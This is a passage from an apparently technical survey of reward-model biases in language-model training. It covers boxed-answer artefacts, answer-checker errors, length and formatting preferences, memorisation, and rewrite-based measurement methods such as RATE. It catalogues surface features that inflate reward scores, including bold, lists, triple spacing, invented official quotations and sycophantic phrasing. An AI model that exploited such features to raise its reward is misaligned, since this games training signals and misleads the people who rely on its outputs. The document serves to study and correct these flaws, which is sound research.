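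$$0.95^9\approx 63\%$$

of cases, and in more if its errors clustered on the same problems. Thirty per cent is well below that, so the high scores on RewardBench overstated how well these models could judge mathematics. RewardMATH changes the markers, the authorship and the wrong answers all at once, however, so it can't show how much of the overstatement came from the box.

### Where the preference could have come from

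The artefact is in a test set, so the reward model's preference for boxed answers must have come from somewhere else, unless the test set leaked into the training data.

Pretraining is one possible reason a reward model might favour boxed answers. Boxes mark the answer in the reference solutions to MATH and in text that imitates them, and those solutions are nearly always correct. A language model trained on many of them could associate the box with expert work before it is trained as a reward model.

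The preference data could also contain the artefact. PRM800K covers thousands of MATH problems that are not in RewardBench, and its solutions have the same header. A developer who paired those solutions with the boxed reference solutions, as RewardBench does, would reproduce the artefact in training data without including any test problems. The training data could also include the test problems themselves, because those problems and both sets of solutions are public.

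Judging by their names, four of the ten models in the table build on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and they lost 23, 15, 8 and 2 points. They shared their pretraining, so later training must at least have changed how much the marker affected the ranking. The four models with the largest losses all come from one developer, Skywork. They include classifiers and judges, come in three sizes and build on two families of language model. Their training data is the most plausible thing they share, so preference data is the best explanation for the size of their losses. Ten models are too few to be sure, and pretraining could still have supplied a weaker preference that the preference data then strengthened.

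Overlap with the benchmark is harder to assess. Wu and colleagues note that a reward model relying only on memory could score 100% before a transformation and 0% after it. None of the ten models comes close to that pattern, so none was simply matching stored responses word for word. But a model that had memorised most of a reference solution could still recognise it after the swap, which changes only the ending. Even InternLM2-20B's steady score is compatible with such memorisation. New problems with the same two markers would be a better test. If the losses were just as large, overlap would not be needed to explain them.

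### Boxes as input to answer checkers

The same marker has a legitimate use in training on problems with known answers. One problem in *e3 math easy*, a training dataset on Hugging Face, is to find how many triangular pieces with a base of 3 inches and a height of 4 inches can come from a pan of brownies measuring 15 by 24 inches. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer within `\boxed{}`. The record contains the correct answer, 60, and specifies a rule-based reward, so a program can extract the contents of the box and compare them with 60. Both correct and incorrect answers include the requested box, so its presence doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

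Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers because of their format, whereas the reward models in the Swap Format test gave wrong answers credit for theirs. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular checkers on four mathematical datasets. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct (precision), but they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average (recall), and 78% on the hardest dataset. Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated to write down.

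Many of the rejected answers differ from the stored answer only trivially. In one example from *TinyV* (2025), the checker expects `f(x) = 2 x` and rejects `f(x)=2x`. Another correct answer fails because it writes infinity without a plus sign. Judging other answers requires some understanding of the question, such as recognising that 180 minutes equals 3 hours.

The choice of checker and its settings can matter greatly. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a comparison in which two checkers, including the original one for MATH, made more errors of both kinds than the alternatives. It warns that Math-Verify, a widely used library, can still fail on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such errors, reports that four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of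 equivalent answers. In one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle.

The synthesis also cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. This is consistent with the recall of 86%, because the audit measures the share of rejected answers that were correct, while recall measures the share of correct answers that were accepted. When a policy gets most problems right, many of the rejected answers can be correct even if the checker has good recall.

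Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by having a small language model recheck every answer that the rules had rejected. A policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3% across six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer. However, both Huang and colleagues and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that language models used as checkers can credit responses merely for looking like solutions.

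Rule-based checkers can also put the artefact back into preference data. Suppose a policy solves 60% of its problems and boxes half its answers, regardless of whether they are correct, and the checker can read only boxed answers. Out of 100 responses, it accepts the 30 that are both correct and boxed. The 70 rejected responses are 20 boxed wrong answers, 20 unboxed wrong answers and 30 unboxed correct ones. If a developer pairs accepted responses with rejected ones, every chosen response has a box but only 29% of the rejected ones do. The box again predicts the label, and this time 43% of the rejected responses are correct. Asking for the box in every prompt makes this less likely, and discarding responses with no readable answer, instead of labelling them rejected, would remove the unboxed ones.

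## How a small correlation in the data becomes a learned preference

Suppose a reward model looks at only two things: the quality $q$ of a response, and whether the response contains a marker, such as a box or bold text. Let $m$ be 1 if the marker is there and 0 if it isn't. The score is

$$r=a\,q+b\,m,$$

and training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. Real reward models have far more weights, and nobody gives them a measurement of quality, but two weights are enough to show how a formatting habit in the data turns into a preference.

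### How training divides the credit

Write $\Delta q$ and $\Delta m$ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. The margin is $d=a\,\Delta q+b\,\Delta m$. The slope of $-\ln\sigma(d)$ is $-(1-\sigma(d))$, so a step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss moves the weights in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}=(1-\sigma(d))\,\Delta q,\qquad -\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b}=(1-\sigma(d))\,\Delta m.$$

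The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ is the prediction error, the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong response. The updates to the two weights share this factor and differ only in $\Delta q$ and $\Delta m$, so a weight moves only when its feature differs between the two responses. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

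Now suppose every chosen response has the marker and no rejected response does, as in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and the quality gap is always 0.2. The margin is $0.2a+b$ in every pair, so the labels constrain only that sum. With $a=20$ and $b=0$, the margin is 4 and the loss is 0.018. The margin and loss are the same with $a=0$ and $b=4$, although the reward then doesn't depend on quality. More data of the same kind would never distinguish the two models.

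If both weights start at zero, gradient descent increases $b$ five times as fast as $a$, because the marker gap is five times the quality gap. When the margin reaches 4, $b$ is about 3.85 and $a$ about 0.77, so the marker accounts for 96% of the margin. Exchanging the markers, as in the Swap Format test, changes the margin to −3.7. If the quality gaps vary between pairs, the weights are no longer perfectly interchangeable, but $b$ alone still ranks every pair correctly.

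If a pair is identical except for the marker, $\Delta q$ is zero, so the margin is $b$. The weight $a$ doesn't change, and the whole update of $1-\sigma(b)$ goes to $b$.

Most real data lie between these extremes, with the marker on the chosen side in some pairs and on the rejected side in others. If quality doesn't help predict those labels, training settles where $\sigma(b)$ equals the share of pairs that the marked response wins. For lists in the sample of Skywork's training data, that share was 65.5%, which gives $b=\ln(0.655/0.345)\approx 0.64$. The reward model's predicted probability then matches the labels, but any positive $b$ ranks the marked response first whenever quality is equal, so a 65.5% tendency in the labels becomes a 100% preference in the ranking.

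If the marked responses are also better and the reward model can detect the difference in quality, $a$ accounts for part of the preference for them and $b$ is smaller. But $b$ still includes the effect of any difference in quality that the reward model can't detect.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, derive the general version for a classifier, whose last layer multiplies a vector $h$ of internal features by a vector of weights. The update to those weights is proportional to

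$$(1-\sigma(d))\,\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big),$$

so two pairs with the same prediction error can produce updates of very different sizes. When Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal errors, the gradients grew with the distance between the two internal representations. Among the RewardBench categories, Reasoning had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. A working program and a buggy one may differ in a single line, whereas a refusal and a harmful answer have little in common. By this formula, a marker that changes the representation a lot can take more credit than the subtle error that actually decided the label.

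A reward model can learn a spurious correlation and still be highly accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots. One robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and in nearly all the examples it approached from the front. The reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of its absolute value, so it scored a spoon behind the head higher than one at the mouth. It was trained on 52,326 preferences and ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly. A robot trained on its scores succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

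### Injecting a preference for bold and lists

Zhang and colleagues tested how few examples it takes to create a format preference. They built a base set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed by more than 1.0, and removed every example with the pattern they wanted to study. They then took open-model responses that contained bold text or a list, made a copy of each without that pattern, and added the pairs to the training data with the formatted version as the chosen response. They trained each reward model from Llama-3-8B-it for one epoch.

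The test used 200 pairs per pattern, made in the same way. The table shows how often the formatted version won, with a tie counting as half a win. Except in the last row, the bold and list figures come from separate reward models.

| Added pairs, as a share of the base set | Bold wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
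| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% list together | 83.0% | 80.0% |

The doses come to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs. Even at 0.70%, a training batch of 128 pairs contained slightly less than one added pair on average.

The two-feature reward explains why so few added pairs were enough. In those pairs, the whole gradient acts on $b$. In the rest of the data, $\Delta m$ is zero because the filter had removed the pattern, so nothing pushes $b$ back down. The added pairs made up only 0.7% of the data but provided all of the direct evidence about bold. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 0.7% would be enough to outweigh the other pairs in a dataset where bold is common in both preferred and rejected responses.

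In a second test, closer to ordinary practice, Zhang and colleagues skipped the filter and added nothing to the data. The bold version won 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. In UltraFeedback as a whole, bold and lists are only somewhat more common in preferred responses than in the others. A modest correlation evidently became a strong preference, although the correlation may be stronger in the pairs the researchers kept, whose ratings differ more.

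The toy reward doesn't explain everything in the table. If every response got the same bonus, the win rate would jump to 100% as soon as $b$ turned positive. Instead it climbs gradually, presumably because the bonus varies between responses and becomes positive for more of them as the dose grows. The toy reward also doesn't explain why 100 pairs had a large effect for lists but little effect for bold. Bold isn't simply harder to learn, because it tended to dominate when the two were combined in equal proportions. Zhang and colleagues therefore used twice as many list pairs in the combined run.

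The reward model in the top row was trained on preference data with no bold, yet it still preferred bold 57.5% of the time. With 200 pairs, chance alone would give a result within seven points of 50% about 95% of the time, so this leftover bias is probably real but small. Filtering sets the gradient on $b$ to zero, so $b$ stays at its initial value, which need not be zero in a network that begins as a chat model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* supports this with evidence from a different area. It studied ten leading open reward models and found that those built on Llama favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma favour words about communion, even when the preference data and training procedure are identical. Llama-3-8B-it also uses a lot of bold in its own responses. But it uses a lot of lists too, and the filtered reward model was neutral on those, so inheritance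 explains at most part of the bias.

### Length, the first documented case

Length was the first such preference that researchers studied in detail in language-model reward models. From 2020 onwards, several groups had noticed that responses get longer after RLHF, and had largely attributed this to PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced it mainly to the reward models. They used three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (synthetic dialogues). Always picking the longer response would match the label in only 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively. Yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The correlation was strongest on WebGPT, where length predicted the label least well. The reward model there was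 only 61.5% accurate, so it had probably learned little else that could outweigh length.

Developers have since worked to remove this bias, and some of their reward models now sometimes penalise long answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then had a language model lengthen the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. After the change, an older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time, up from 49.5%, because it favours long answers. The accuracy of four newer reward models fell by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points, with the largest fall, from 81.2% to 56.2%, in a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, however, the newer models' scores still rise with length, with rank correlations between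 0.27 and 0.47.

### What reward models memorise

A reward model can lower its training loss by learning a general rule or by memorising individual pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, set out to separate the two. They adapted a measure from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which was meant to distinguish memory of particular texts from common knowledge, such as that Paris is a city in France. For a preference pair, counterfactual memorisation is

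$$\text{CM}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair in the training data}\big]}_{\text{seen}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair held out}\big]}_{\text{held out}}.$$

If reward models give the chosen response a probability of 0.95 when trained on the pair and 0.35 when not, the pair's CM is 0.60. CM is zero both for a pair that gets 0.95 either way and for one that gets 0.20 either way, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two probabilities separately.

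To estimate the averages, they trained 25 reward models per dataset from Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different selection of users. For every pair, 20 models were trained on it and five were not. They trained the models for three epochs, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one, so the models probably memorised more than a developer's models would.

PRISM has 57,900 pairs of responses from 21 language models, and users rated the responses from 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has 137,000 pairs, all written by one language model. Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by 84 features of the responses, such as length, emotion and politeness, plus whatever the datasets record about users, ratings and models. A small neural network then predicted the seen and held-out probabilities from these features. The table shows how much each of four groups of features contributed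 to those predictions on average, regardless of direction.

| Feature group | PRISM, seen | PRISM, held out | Community, seen | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the users' preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which language models wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | — | — |
| The user's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

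The reward models did better on training pairs where users had a stronger preference (easy pairs), but the strength of the preference mattered much less on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a reward model should learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. Their explanation is that widening the margin on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss. The effect is partly built in on PRISM, where the training loss included the users' ratings. The loss for Community Alignment did not include them, yet the effect is larger there. Singhal and colleagues found something similar in 2023. Most training pairs stayed near a margin of zero, and the few with large margins mostly followed the length rule, including many that the reward model got confidently wrong.

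**Shortcuts specific to a dataset.** On PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the responses mattered more than any other group of features. The reward models never saw the names, so they must have picked up on patterns in each model's responses. Their ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' own, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. They had learned which models users usually preferred and memorised the exceptions. When a user preferred a response from a generally less popular model, the reward models did somewhat worse on pairs they had trained on and much worse on new ones.

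Community Alignment has no such shortcut, because all its responses come from the same model. On this dataset, the reward models did unusually badly on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users wrote about the same topics as everyone else and in English of similar quality, but nearly all joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the reward models picked up something about this wave. Education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily that it is hard to separate their effects.

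Length and complexity influenced the reward models' rankings about twice as much on held-out pairs as on pairs seen in training. The models favoured longer responses in new pairs, and ranked exceptions correctly only after memorising them. Many of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs had a very short chosen response, sometimes a single word. The models also learned a general preference for responses that did what the user asked, but had to memorise the cases in which users preferred a refusal.

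None of the 84 features is Markdown, so the study provides only indirect evidence about formatting. In a separate analysis that extracted features automatically, formatting appeared repeatedly in Community Alignment, but across the full range of pairs, from well learned to badly learned. All the results are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. A smaller run on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave almost the same ranking of feature groups. It is not known whether the ranking holds for reward models many times larger.

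### Sensitivity to the style of particular language models

PRISM records which model wrote each response, but most text comes without such a label. Fein and colleagues measured the same sensitivity without needing one, by asking how typical a response is of a given language model. For a model $m$, they took the log-probability of response $y$ per byte of text and subtracted the median of the same quantity across the other models in a panel of ten:

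$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{\ln P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)},\qquad \Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x).$$

The subtraction is needed because every model assigns a high probability to bland, predictable text. A high $\Delta s_m$ means that the response is more natural for model $m$ than for the others. Fein and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the scores of five reward models, on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. A positive correlation means that the reward model tends to give higher scores to responses in the style of $m$, and a negative correlation means that it tends to give them lower scores.

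The average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the responses rank. Correlations with the styles of some individual language models were stronger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest corresponding to about 14% of the variation. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama tended to give lower scores to the style of Llama-2-7B-chat (−0.21), while the older DeBERTa model tended to score that style higher (0.16) and the style of Gemma-2-9B lower (−0.23).

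Fein and colleagues interpret these correlations as contamination of the reward, but their measure doesn't control for quality. Text that a better language model is likely to produce may be better text, and Qwen2.5 is a stronger family than Llama 2. But quality can't easily explain the whole pattern. Gemma-2-9B is also much stronger than Llama 2, yet the DeBERTa model ranks Llama 2's style above Gemma's, and none of the five reward models shows more than a weak preference for Gemma's style.

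A reward model's bias toward its own base model doesn't explain the pattern either. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen 3 has a correlation of only 0.06 with the Qwen 3 model of that size, compared with 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-7B. The preference data are a more likely source, since they contain many responses from these model families. If one family's responses win more often, its phrasing has the same role as the marker in the two-feature reward. But unlike a box or a pair of asterisks, phrasing is spread over the whole response, so nobody can delete it and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

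## Testing reward models with counterfactual rewrites

Comparing a reward model's average score for responses with bold text to its average for those without can suggest a preference for bold that doesn't exist. In the earlier example, a strong language model used bold in 60% of its responses and a weak one in 10%. Suppose the reward model ignores bold and gives every response from the strong model 3 points and every response from the weak one 1 point. If both models wrote the same number of responses, the strong model wrote six sevenths of those with bold but only four thirteenths of those without. The averages are 2.71 with bold and 1.62 without, so bold appears to be worth 1.1 points.

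*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison the naive method and points out that more data can't fix it. A counterfactual rewrite avoids the problem by keeping the author, topic and reasoning the same, so they can't explain a difference in score, but the result still depends on the quality of the rewrite.

### Three ways to make a rewrite

A program can make the simplest rewrites by rule. It can delete the asterisks around bold words, or exchange a box for a header as in the Swap Format test, without changing the wording. Anyone can repeat these edits exactly. But rules only work for features that a program can find and remove cleanly. Deleting the hyphens from a list, for example, leaves a column of fragments instead of prose.

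A language model can edit features that no simple rule covers, such as length, tone or jargon. To change the sentiment of a response, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to adjust the sentiment "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o nearly always corrected spelling mistakes anyway, and when the response was a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it. It also did poorly where the feature didn't apply. One neutral response was a question about whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square. After two changes of sentiment, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

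A paraphrase rewords the whole response and keeps its meaning. It can change habits of phrasing that can't be removed by deleting text. Because it changes many features at once, it is more useful in benchmarks that test whether scores are stable than for measuring the effect of one feature.

### Win rates for single patterns

Zhang and colleagues also applied their removal test to seven existing models from 2023 or 2024, using 200 pairs per pattern. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the pattern. As before, a tie counts as half, and a result between 43% and 57% is compatible with the unbiased value of 50%.

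| Model | Kind | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Pairwise model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Classifier with several scores | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
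| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Classifier | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | Classifier | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Implicit reward | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

A model can be neutral on one pattern and strongly biased on another. ArmoRM, which combines separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, had no detectable preference on lists but chose the bold version 98% of the time. FsfairX was biased against emojis, choosing the version with them only 15% of the time.

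FsfairX's preferences on all six patterns have the same direction as those in its training data, RLHFlow-Preference, even though the difference for emojis in the data was tiny. Zhang and colleagues report a similar match between Zephyr and UltraFeedback, but their own counts don't support it well. Zephyr favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time, although they are rarer in UltraFeedback's preferred responses. It also disfavoured bold and emojis, which are more common in those responses. Counting patterns in the training data therefore can't replace testing the model.

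OffsetBias is FsfairX retrained on data meant to remove several biases. Its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. The new data did not target formatting, so a developer who tested only for the intended biases would have missed these changes.

A win rate, like ranking accuracy, shows the direction of a preference but not its size, so ArmoRM's 98% could come from a small or a large bonus for bold text.

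### Rewriting twice

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures the size of the effect and corrects for the rewriter's unwanted changes. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be versions of the same response that differ only in the feature. The target is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1))-r(X,Y(0))\big].$$

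Taking this average only over responses that already have the feature gives the effect on the treated (ATT), and taking it only over those that lack the feature gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). The two can differ a lot. For example, removing the list from assembly instructions may lower the reward more than adding a list to a message of condolence would raise it. The removal test of Zhang and colleagues covers only responses that already had the pattern, so it can't show how a reward model would score responses if a policy began adding the pattern everywhere.

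To illustrate the correction, suppose a solution with a boxed answer scores 4.0. A language model removes the box, and the new version scores 2.5, so the box seems to add 1.5 points. But the language model also reworded some sentences, and the reward model may have scored the new wording lower. The developer then asks the language model to put the box back, and the restored version scores 3.4. The original and restored versions both have a box, so the 0.6-point difference between them is the effect of rewriting. The version without the box and the restored version have both been rewritten, so the difference between them, $3.4-2.5=0.9$, is a better estimate of the box's effect.

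In general, write $\text{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that sets the feature to $w$. The estimate for one response is

$$\delta=\begin{cases} r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-r\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature,}\\[2pt] r\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

Neither line uses the score of the original response. The average of $\delta$ over responses with the feature estimates the ATT, the average over those without it estimates the ATU, and the average over all responses estimates the ATE.

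The proof that this works splits the score into two parts, $r=g(W,Z)+h(\xi)$. Here $Z$ stands for everything the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it may disturb, such as the spelling. For a response with the feature,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta]=g(1,Z)+\mathbb{E}[h(\xi'')]-g(0,Z)-\mathbb{E}[h(\xi')]=g(1,Z)-g(0,Z),$$

where $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the disturbed features after one and two rewrites. The two averages of $h$ cancel if the rewriter disturbs the text in the same way on average, whether it is adding the feature or removing it and whether the text is new to it or already rewritten. This isn't guaranteed. Turning a list into prose may add linking words that disappear when the list returns, and then the linking words count as part of the effect of the list. If the second rewrite in the example had cost another 0.2 points, the box would really be worth 1.1.

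The proof also assumes that the score is the sum of its two parts. This would be false if a reward model gave a box a larger bonus in rough notes than in polished prose. RATE would then measure the bonus for polished prose, because it scores only text the rewriter has produced. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient. They tested the method where they had good reason to expect a particular answer.

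One test of RATE used film reviews, with spelling mistakes added only to those that began with a vowel. The true effect of starting with a vowel on the reward should be about zero. One such review, full of typos, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the number of typos grew, while RATE's stayed near zero.

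Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should again be near zero. Reber and colleagues gradually changed the mix of reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate rose steeply, the single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate hardly changed.

The correction matters for real reward models too. ArmoRM scored a short forum answer about video-game controls, written without capital letters, at 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and its shortened rewrite of that version scored 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 when the longer version is compared with the original, but only 0.007 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite. Most of the apparent reward for length seems to have been for tidier writing.

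For several leading reward models of 2024, naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. They also found that OffsetBias improved on FsfairX's length bias by less than the naive comparison implied. Their objection applies to the correlations between length and score that Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023, since longer answers may also have been better. It applies less to Fein and colleagues' test, which lengthened correct solutions, although a single rewrite may have changed more than their length. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the double rewrite is cheap enough to be routine.

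### Comparing reward models with people

RATE shows how much a feature changes the score but not how much it should. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's double rewrite to make the pairs they showed to raters. Besides structure (mainly lists), they studied length, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each feature. In pair $i$, $y_i$ is the base response, $y_i'$ is the version with more of the feature, and $h_i$ is 1 if most raters preferred $y_i'$ and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

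$$\text{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}\big[r(y_i')>r(y_i)\big],\qquad \text{Miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big|\mathbb{1}\big[r(y_i')>r(y_i)\big]-h_i\Big|.$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the raters. A model can have the same skew as the raters and still disagree with them often. If raters prefer the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs and the model prefers it in the other 50, the raters and the model both have a skew of 50%, but the miscalibration is 100%.

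Sycophancy was a milder case of this. The four reward models, all trained on Skywork's 2024 preference data, chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them in about 41% of pairs. Miscalibration was above 50%, worse than chance, for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for structure. Three general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, used as judges, preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

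Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for the raters and +0.36 for the reward models. So the raters mildly disliked these features overall, while the reward models tended to give higher scores to responses with more of them.

The training data partly explain the preference for jargon. When only one response in a Skywork pair contained jargon, annotators chose that response 54.4% of the time. As with lists, a reward model can turn a tendency this small into a consistent preference. Raters who saw jargon in isolation liked it less than the training labels implied, perhaps because jargon in the training data often accompanied expertise.

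The rewrites for some features also changed the substance. In the example for length, a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise became one that also mentioned jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, which added facts and jargon. Rewriting twice can't remove this error, because the rewriter adds the extra facts when it lengthens the text and probably removes them when it shortens it. With 100 pairs per feature, small differences between people and models are also uncertain.

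### Searching for unknown biases

All these tests need someone to name the feature first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to propose the features. It studies Skywork-V2-8B, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average, but a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time.

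They first checked familiar patterns. The table shows how much each pattern changes the score on average, both on a broad mixture of prompts and on requests for how-to guides.

| Prompts | Bold | Italic | List | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad mixture | +0.39 | −0.60 | +0.02 | −1.02 | −0.84 | −0.48 | −2.20 |
| How-to guides | +1.04 | −0.74 | +2.30 | −0.64 | −0.10 | −0.86 | −1.48 |

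The average effect of a list is zero on the broad mixture but 2.30 points on how-to guides, where a list of steps often helps the reader. This is closer to the desired behaviour than a fixed bonus would be. Skywork-V2-8B also lowers its score for emojis, which Skywork's 2024 judge preferred 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues searched for new biases separately on each of 20 topics, such as political opinions or debugging in Python. Six open language models answered the prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. Another language model compared answers to the same prompt and suggested features that distinguished the high scorers. The researchers inverted the scores it saw, so that it looked for flaws in answers that had actually scored well. A rewriter then added each suggested feature to existing answers to measure its effect. The researchers kept the most promising features, had a language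 model write variations on them, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they tested the remaining features on new prompts, using three rewriters from different companies.

This process showed that Skywork-V2-8B often scores text higher when it has three spaces between words. It started from an answer with a typo, which led to the suggestion "minor spelling or typographical errors". Such errors lowered the score by 0.40 and doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing, the next variation, raised it by 0.91. In the final test on political questions, triple spacing added 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred it only 2% of the time.

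The effect depends heavily on the topic. Triple spacing added 2.37 points to answers about conspiracy theories but subtracted 2.20 from answers about Python and 3.68 from workplace emails. It clearly raised the score on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly lowered it on seven. An average over all topics would have hidden most of this variation. The finding is easy to check with a rule-based edit, because a program can insert spaces without changing the words.

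Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the final test, and ten met both conditions with statistical significance. Several of these concern substance, such as adding an invented quotation from an official. Ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!" failed the test, but it is still an artefact in the sense used here, because it raised the score by about 0.9 points while the judge had no preference either way. The definition requires the judge to prefer answers without the feature, so it misses harmless decoration that raises the score.

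Wang and colleagues found that their rewriters added the intended feature in at least 91% of cases for all but one candidate. A language model gave at least 95% of each rewriter's edits 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing nothing else. But the rewriters' effects on individual answers were only moderately correlated, at 0.51 to 0.53. For long bullets in answers about TikTok, the average gain was 6.37 points with GPT-5 mini but only 0.27 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.99 with Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5 mini had probably changed something else as well. It was also the only rewriter used during the search, so the search would tend to select features for which its unintended changes raised the score. This candidate failed the final test, which used three rewriters to catch such cases.

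To save money, the study compared each rewrite with the original answer instead of a second rewrite, so some of the gains in score may come from tidier text. This is plausible because five of the six models that wrote the answers had at most 9 billion parameters. Tidier text is a poor explanation for the effect of triple spacing, which lowered the score on seven topics.

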